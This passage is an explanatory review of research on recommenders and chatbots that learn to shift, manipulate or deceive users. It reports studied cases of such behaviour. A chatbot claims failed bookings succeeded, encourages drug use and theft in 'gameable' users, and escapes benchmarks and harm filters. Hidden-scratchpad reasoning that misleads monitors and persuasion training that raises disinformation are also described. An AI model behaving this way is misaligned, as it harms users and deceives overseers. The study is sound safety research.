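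### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can score well either in the intended way or by changing its future inputs. The first is a prediction problem with two random targets that both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step, but removes the other target's variance from the error at the next.

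The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{it cooperated last time}] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[\text{it cooperates now}] - \tfrac12.$$

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages $-\tfrac12$. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to change the environment, so a myopic agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

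The response term explains what happens. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ at every step, its average reward is

$$J(p) = p - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12.$$

The first $p$ comes from the previous action and the second from the current one. A myopic policy gradient treats the previous action as given, so its slope is $-\tfrac12$ and it makes cooperation less likely. Adding the response term, $+1$, gives a full gradient of $+\tfrac12$. Ordinary REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero passed the test by learning to defect, and the ordinary learner in the prediction problem also passed.

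Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning rates and other settings, without changing the reward function or the myopic gradient step. The method trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and then slightly alters every learner's settings. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners now often failed both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner's past actions affect its own later rewards. A learner with $p = 0.6$ averages $-0.2$ and one with $p = 0.4$ averages $-0.3$, so the copying step favours the more cooperative learner, even though every gradient step in both learners reduces cooperation.

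This outer loop reveals the incentive partly because it can evaluate learners over a longer period than the gradient step does. That can't be the only reason, because population-based training also produced cooperation when it copied learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between steps also contributes, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so tends to collect the extra point.

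They tested the two explanations separately. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only when the reward being maximised was summed over more than one step. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, a value-based method, with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. This agent mostly repeats its last action, so it samples cooperation mainly after cooperation, when it earns 0, and defection mainly after defection, when it earns $-\tfrac12$. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a particular starting point. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

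The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment after every step. Each learner then inherits a situation that another learner created. If the others cooperate with probability $q$, a learner's average reward becomes $q - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12$, which falls as $p$ rises. Investing in the environment now helps a rival, so the copying step no longer favours it. In both tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of the ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. (Decoupled approval, a training rule for systems that learn from human judgements, relies on a related separation between the action taken and the action judged.)

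A/B tests, such as Meta's, are also outer loops. A developer could therefore make every recommender myopic and still end up choosing the one that changed its users most profitably.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender predicts which article the user will click and puts one article at the top, and the user clicks an article. That type of user then becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much it likes the top article. Its interest in that article's topic also rises slightly, in line with psychological findings that repeated exposure to a claim makes people more likely to believe it.

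The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. When population-based training selected them for accuracy, they became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Faster learning alone might explain part of this, so it is more informative to compare recommenders at equal accuracy. The selected recommenders had caused larger shifts than the ordinary ones at accuracies above about 60%, but smaller shifts below that level.

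Here, context swapping slowed learning in the ordinary recommenders and didn't noticeably reduce the shift in the selected ones. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the site drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy are wrong in another. A real platform would probably have this problem too, since its user groups also develop differently. The main result also held only when the types of user started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Since the researchers built both kinds of shift into the simulation, it can show that selection amplifies a shift but not how large the shift would be on a real site.

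### User tampering

When a recommender maximises engagement over a long series of visits, the incentive comes from within the gradient step, rather than from outside it as in population-based training. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this case with a causal influence diagram, a graph of the recommender's decisions, its rewards and the other variables in the problem, with arrows showing which affect which.

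A simple diagram would include only what the recommender observes. The recommendation $A_t$ affects the next observed state $S_{t+1}$, which is a record of clicks, and the record determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this leaves something out. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable $c_t$ for the user's actual interests, with an arrow from $c_t$ to the next state. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to later interests, because what people read can change what they care about. This creates a second route from recommendations to reward:

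$$A_t \rightarrow c_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}.$$

User tampering is learnable if the recommender can gain reward by changing users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a trained recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs, in any state, from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected users' interests. Under this definition, harmless adjustments to changing tastes also count as exploitation.

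The paper distinguishes this from reward tampering, in which a system changes the function that computes its reward. Here the reward function stays fixed at one point per click, and the user is part of the environment. The change in the user is therefore a reaction within an episode, which the standard policy gradient includes in full.

That difference also rules out some existing remedies for reward tampering. They require that the states the system observes contain no information about the hidden variable, but a recommender needs a record of clicks to learn what people like. Another remedy would reward the system according to a model of the user's original interests, but someone who later became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

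Kasirzadeh and Evans tested what an algorithm learns by simulating a service that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The other users are a moderate left user, a centrist and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

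Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 10%. A recommender that shows only left-wing articles can expect $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, the left-wing click rate reaches its ceiling of 0.75, and the expected total rises to $7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.75 \approx 18$. Even one right-wing article increases the expected total if at least eight left-wing articles follow it. A recommender that counted only the next click would never show a right-wing article to raise later clicks.

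Q-learning found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode inferring their views, mainly by showing left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although few users clicked on them, and in the second half it returned to left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It gave centrists what they already liked, because their interests couldn't change in this simulation. The same three phases appeared with partisan users whose starting interests had not occurred in training, and retraining led to the same strategy.

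Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple comparison policy that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has received the most clicks per recommendation. Its total reward was similar to the trained policy's. They take this as a sign that training can produce a manipulative policy even when manipulation adds little reward. But about a third of the random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, so the comparison policy also polarises users. A policy that avoided opposing articles would have better measured how much reward manipulation adds.

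They recommend caution about such systems and suggest a combined recommender in which the part that represents the user's interests doesn't use reinforcement learning. Long-horizon learning would serve other parties, such as content creators or society at large. This would remove the direct incentive to change users to get clicks, but a developer would still have to prevent an outer loop from restoring that incentive.

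### Estimating and penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict a recommender's effect on users before anyone deploys it. Their method trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and a formula turns these preferences into choice probabilities. Developers can then simulate a new recommender by repeatedly letting it pick a list of items, sampling the user's choice and updating the estimated preferences.

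They also need a way to tell which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good preferences. They name a few "safe" reference points and treat large departures from them as a warning. One reference is the user's initial preferences. Another is how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. If $x_t$ describes the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences at that time and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the reference preferences, the distance from a safe shift is

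$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The product $x_t^\top u_t$ is the item's value to the user. The distance is large when users like what they get but would not have liked it under their reference preferences. For training, Carroll and colleagues add up the value of the chosen items under the current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights.

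In their simulation, users gradually adopt preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. Their choices are less random in some regions of preference space than in others, which makes them easier to satisfy there. A recommender trained with long-horizon reinforcement learning moved almost everyone to the same region. A myopic one did this too, to a lesser degree. The scores for a ten-step interaction were:

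| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Totals may differ from the sum of the entries because of rounding.)

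Users of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender were the most satisfied, but the items they consumed had slightly negative value under their earlier preferences. The penalty largely reversed this. It also cut the value under current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which the paper calls slight but a company might consider significant. The improvement in the total is not very surprising, since the penalised recommenders were optimised for that total. It shows that the method can keep preferences near the chosen references, but it doesn't show that users are better off with those preferences.

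These recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users. A real developer would have to rely on the learned model of users, which estimated the harmful long-horizon recommender's total at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. The model still ranked the penalised version higher, and penalised training inside the model produced a recommender with a true total of 15.52. The overestimate is a problem if a company uses it to decide whether a shift is large enough to worry about.

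The choice of reference also matters. A random feed differs from having no recommender, and real users might find it so bad that their behaviour is poor evidence of how their tastes would otherwise develop. The penalty also treats a new interest in chemistry the same as a new belief in a conspiracy theory if random articles would have led to neither. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their references leave out many harmless shifts, so the method will sometimes penalise safe recommenders.

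### Evidence from real users

The claim that real recommenders already do this predates most of these simulations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that systems built to maximise clicks change users' preferences to make them more predictable. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called this a bold and surprising claim and asked what supported it. A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

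Much of the evidence from deployed systems concerns what people see, which is easier to record than what they want. Krueger and colleagues review several such studies. One study of 50,000 internet users in the United States found that social media and search engines were associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. Another found that a recommender offered individuals a narrower range of items over time. Neither finding establishes that the recommender changed anyone's preferences. For example, people whose tastes were narrowing anyway would also get narrower recommendations.

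Experiments can separate the two explanations. For *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that repeated messages from the other political side. Republicans became noticeably more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the shift could have been chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite this research as the basis for their simulated users, who react equally strongly on both sides. The experiment supports the idea that content can move opinions in the direction the simulation assumes, but the researchers chose the content, and no recommender was optimizing for clicks gained by changing opinions.

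*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested deployed recommenders by giving some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. This is evidence against large, quick effects on politics. It is weaker evidence against slow effects or changes that had already happened, because most participants had used the algorithmic feed for years and removing it might not reverse its effects. The study did not measure tastes in entertainment or shopping, where people may hold their preferences less firmly.

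The simulations therefore support the claim that ordinary training can find and use changes in users' preferences if two conditions hold. First, recommendations must move preferences in a direction that raises later reward. Second, either the gradient step or an outer loop must cover enough time to include that gain. The second condition is realistic, since YouTube and Meta have both worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations. The first is uncertain, and the simulations assume it. Real tastes also depend on friends, school, work and the news, which the simulations left out.

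A small effect could still matter over a long enough period. Showing the strong left user an opposing article immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks. Total expected clicks still increase if the article raises the user's left-wing click rate by more than $0.75/n$, where $n$ is the number of recommendations still to come. The required rise is about 2.6% with 29 recommendations to come, but only 0.075% with 1,000, provided the effect lasts. A typical field experiment would not detect an effect that small. A platform with billions of recorded clicks might, although the learning algorithm would also have to attribute the effect to the right article among hundreds.

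### Whose standard counts

Even a perfect measurement of the shift would not settle whether it was bad, because a user whose tastes have changed may sincerely prefer a feed they would have hated a year earlier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Standard policy gradients assume an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of possible cognitive states $c$, which include whatever affects a person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

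In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob would rate the system's actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

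A recommender that adds up clicks or ratings as they come in scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over $H$ steps, leaving natural Bob alone earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns $-100$ at the first step and 100 at each later one, or $100H - 200$ in total. Leaving him alone earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories earns more over three (100 versus 30), and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for two cognitive states where the user can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal.

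Adding the numbers like this assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which the ratings don't guarantee. If conspiracy-theorist Bob used a scale one tenth as large, showing the theories would earn $-100$ and then 10 per step, and its total would never catch up. The two Bobs can't settle the scale themselves either, because each could exaggerate his ratings to get the outcome he wants.

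Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use. The table applies them to Bob over three steps, starting from his natural state.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Show theories | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show theories | Ignores his earlier objections |
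| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone | Keeps his first opinions in place |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Can still push people into a life they come to dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, if the system leaves his development unchanged | Leave him alone | Excludes helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, for one step only | Leave him alone | Permits clickbait |
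| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to select |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob | Leave him alone | Any version can veto a change |

Final reward is the most permissive notion. Even with a single step, showing the theories scores 100 against 10, because the user rates the action after it has made him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this notion, since people judge a chatbot's reply after it could have persuaded them.

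Initial reward gives the intuitive answer for Bob only because he starts in the natural state. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward would favor showing him more theories and converting him back if he lost interest. Regularly retraining the system on his current opinions may not help, since he would ask for more theories. Judging by initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though once he is a poet, he rates every further step at −10. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

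A short horizon protects natural Bob but not someone who faces clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user distrust the service later, and a myopic system's objective leaves out that later loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive for one kind of unwanted influence while creating an incentive for another, so no single horizon is safe in every case.

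Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the doubtful influence in these examples, but they are very cautious. ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that

$$EU_c(\pi) \geq EU_c(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every cognitive state } c,$$

where $EU_c$ is the expected total reward as the person in state $c$ would judge it. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some version of the person without making it worse for another. For Bob, only inaction passes. His natural self gives three steps of inaction a total of 30, and replacing even one of them with a conspiracy theory lowers that to −80. In many realistic settings people's possible selves will disagree about something, and the system would then have very little left that it was allowed to do.

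This caution has a drawback, because some influence is welcome. People use tutors and therapists to change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. ParetoUD can allow lessons for a language student who wants them beforehand and is glad of them afterwards. Diana's case is harder for it to handle. She is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She objects to being nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her next time, even if she is tired and objects again.

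The paper gives Diana the same numbers as Bob, with a nudge in place of the conspiracy theory and her energised self in place of the conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana at least sometimes, but few would want a recommender to convert Bob. Any rule that depends only on the rewards and transition probabilities must still treat the two cases alike. Both interventions are acceptable under real-time reward and forbidden under ParetoUD.

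The numbers seem to leave out what matters, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether the person had agreed to be pushed. Carroll and colleagues concede that their framework has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change. On a good day, Diana might sign up for the trainer and authorise it to ignore her complaints on bad days. A developer could build that permission into the rules, but would then have to decide how long it lasts and whether Diana can cancel it when she is tired, neither of which can be determined from clicks alone.

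## Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings

Training on users' ratings can reward a chatbot for influencing the people who rate it. Companies have good reasons to use these ratings, which cost nothing, arrive in large numbers and track customer satisfaction. OpenAI trained on them for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far this influence can go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (The first author is Marcus Williams, not the Williams who named REINFORCE.) They had language models play the users because trying out harmful advice on real people would be unethical.

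### The simulated users and the training method

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already had safety training. It held conversations in four settings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for them.

| Setting | Situation | Topics | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | 12 | 1 |
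| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | 4 | 2 |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 8 | 2 |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals a political view | 4 | 1 |

Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did this because Llama's ratings were not realistic enough. The rating model's prompt described what the user wanted. Some overspenders, for example, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the advice setting, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the harmful action. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies.

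In each round of training, the researchers sampled 160 openings per environment and had the current model respond. They labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then updated the model on these. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. No opening appeared twice in a run, so if the 160 applies to each topic, the 3,200 openings per topic allow at most 20 rounds.

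The update rule was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. For a labelled reply $y$ in conversation $x$, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\pm\, w(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with a plus sign for thumbs-up and a minus sign for thumbs-down. The weight $w$ is positive and shrinks once the reply has become much more or much less likely than under a reference model. REINFORCE uses the same gradient of the log-probability but multiplies it by the reward minus a baseline. Both methods therefore make a kind of reply more common if it tends to earn high ratings. The proof that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward does not carry over to KTO, because seven eighths of the conversations have no effect on the update and the rest count only as good or bad. In preliminary experiments, a method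 that fine-tunes only on the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

The simulated users kept the same weights and prompts throughout training, so the response term was zero and the models learned only from reactions within an episode. Making the system myopic wouldn't have helped, since episodes in the therapy and politics settings contained only one reply. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and didn't significantly increase harm.

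### What the models learned

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

In therapy chats, the model learned to encourage gambling, theft, violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from work to sell was only borrowing. On the most harmful topics, a GPT-4o-mini judge eventually rated every conversation harmful.

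The booking model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the advice setting, the model left out risks, which led more users to go ahead. For example, it reassured a transplant patient who wanted to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The politics model already agreed with users often before training, and afterwards it agreed with the most extreme views, including support for political violence.

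These habits spread beyond the situations in which they had been rewarded. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings. Harm also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

### How training targets 2% of users

So far, every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but many people in therapy would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated encouragement highly, and others, who wanted the chatbot to discourage them. The chatbot also saw notes, presented as memories of earlier conversations, that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

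Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. According to the team's blog post of the same title, the share of gameable users had almost no effect on how much the model harmed them.

The form of the objective explains this. If $c$ stands for what the chatbot can see about a user, the average rating is

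$$J(\theta) = \sum_c P(c)\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c,a)\big].$$

When the model can respond differently to each $c$, it can raise each term separately. $P(c)$ scales each group's contribution to the gradient, so the model learns more slowly how to respond to a small group, but the direction of learning doesn't reverse. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. A chatbot that can't tell users apart loses 2.88 points on average by encouraging everyone, so training makes encouragement rarer. A chatbot that can tell them apart gains 0.06 points on average by encouraging only the gameable users, since the other users' ratings don't fall.

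The blog post adds that the number of examples from gameable users probably matters more than their share. If 2% of a company's 100 million users were gameable, the company would have two million examples from them.

### Why standard tests miss it

If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them, and the harmful ones barely change an average over all conversations. Standard benchmarks may not elicit the behaviour at all, because their prompts lack the notes that set it off. The conference version of the study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), gives scores on two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, with higher scores being worse.

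| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model scored worse on the tests when all therapy users were gameable. An early version of the paper called such changes small, but Micah Carroll, the other lead author, conceded in an online reply to a critic that this was a mistake. However, the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same. Carroll expected much worse scores if the benchmark prompts included the notes about gameable users. But a developer would have to know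 which notes to add, and neither sycophancy test measures manipulation directly.

### Why safety data and filters often failed

One attempted remedy was to mix safety data from two public collections of preference judgements, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Harm in therapy chats fell little, even when this data made up 75% of the training examples. Benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked. A likely reason the harm persisted is that the safety data mostly taught good behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the model already behaved well, and contained little about the users who rewarded harm.

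Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried filtering with a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used some rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best across all settings, and the benefits didn't add up when they combined versions.

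In therapy and politics, the model became harmful even though the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. Among the mild replies that passed, slightly more encouraging ones earned higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from this difference. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Discarded conversations don't contribute to the update, so training reinforced milder versions of the extreme replies without making the extreme ones less likely. Using rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples does penalize extreme replies, but it didn't eliminate the harm.

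In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the harm. For bookings, the researchers had even told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. This stopped the model from claiming bookings it hadn't made, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. When one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival, the model warned that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a false booking, which the user would eventually discover.

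### Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad

The researchers trained a model without a scratchpad on therapy chats in which 10% of users were gameable. To see how the trained model would justify its advice, they then told it to plan each reply in a scratchpad that the user couldn't see, and to keep asking why it had each goal.

The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In some of the others it dismissed the doctors' opinion, and in one it reversed their warning and reasoned that he would die without the drug. When asked directly, it answered that recommending drug use was never excusable. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's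 tendency to find arguments for conclusions they already favour.

In rare cases, the model wrote in its scratchpad that exploiting the user's dependence was a goal. This is weak evidence that it was carrying out a plan, because the model gave only vague reasoning unless the instructions were very forceful, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrives at an answer. Still, the result is a problem for developers who monitor written reasoning for bad intentions, because the model expressed concern for the user in most of these scratchpads.

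### Did the notes give the answer away?

Carroll's critic argued that the model hadn't learned to identify manipulable users, because the notes told it directly who they were. Carroll agreed that this was a poor design choice but thought it probably made the result harder to obtain. A safety-trained model should be more careful with someone described as gullible, and the notes didn't reveal that such a user would reward harmful advice. Follow-up experiments replaced the notes on gullibility with other cues:

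| Difference between gameable and other users | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in the opening message | Harm emerged faster than with the original notes |
| Subtle hints in the opening message | The model had trouble telling users apart in one turn, but not in two |
| None at the start | Over several turns, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, against 20% with others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue, in the notes | Harm emerged faster than with the original notes |

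These results support Carroll's reply, but half of the users in the follow-up experiments were gameable. In the example with gains and losses of 3 points, encouragement raises expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any informative cue raises the probability above half for some of them. If only 2% are, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes on gullibility were that strong, but a subtle hint in a message might not be. The study shows that a chatbot can learn to target a 2% minority identified by a clear cue, or a large group identified by weaker ones, but it doesn't test a small minority identified only by weak cues. Carroll expected the same behaviour with noisier cues and agreed that this needed more experiments.

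Real chatbots may have strong cues about a user, because they can store memories of earlier conversations or ask a revealing question first. They usually have no information about the paid raters who judge their replies, so individual raters are harder to target. Paid raters can still have weaknesses that most people share, such as being unable to see that a booking failed.

The simulated ratings are a larger limitation than the notes. The prompts specified that some users wanted approval for harmful decisions, so the experiments can't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues respond that the concern holds even if they are a small minority. Real users would also learn from experience. Someone who arrives at a restaurant and finds no reservation will trust the chatbot less next time, but the simulated conversation ends before that can happen.

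### Competing for customers, voters and attention

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected manipulation, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for harmful side effects of more ordinary goals. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles to work from, and instructed them to remain truthful. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose between two messages.

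In one training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. This is close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. In the other method, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for problems, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Problem | Qwen before | Winners only | With thoughts | Llama before | Winners only | With thoughts |
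|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Campaign populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most rates rose, but many of the changes were small. Under the first method, the number of misleading sales pitches Qwen wrote for 1,024 test products rose from about 9 to 15. Its win rate against the original model barely changed, so the increase can't be a side effect of better sales. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, although its posts became more popular.

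The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it is in the results, because it combines figures from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. So the harm depends on what the audience rewards, as we would expect from the gradient.

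People also compared the sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real ones. The test doesn't show that people would reward false claims after checking them. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer might notice if the case wasn't silicone and return it, but the simulated customers could judge only from the sales pitches.

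### Training an assistant to predict the user's reply

Predicting an audience's thoughts can also make an assistant more useful. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write a hidden draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft if the predicted reply was dissatisfied. It could revise up to three times before showing the user anything. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the user and also replied to the discarded drafts, so that the assistant could learn to predict those replies too.

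Training combined this prediction task with group-relative policy optimization, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of several conversations about the same task. The reward was a task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort, which depended on the number and length of messages. The task score was the correctness of the answer for mathematics, the share of tests passed for programming, and the overlap with a reference document for writing.

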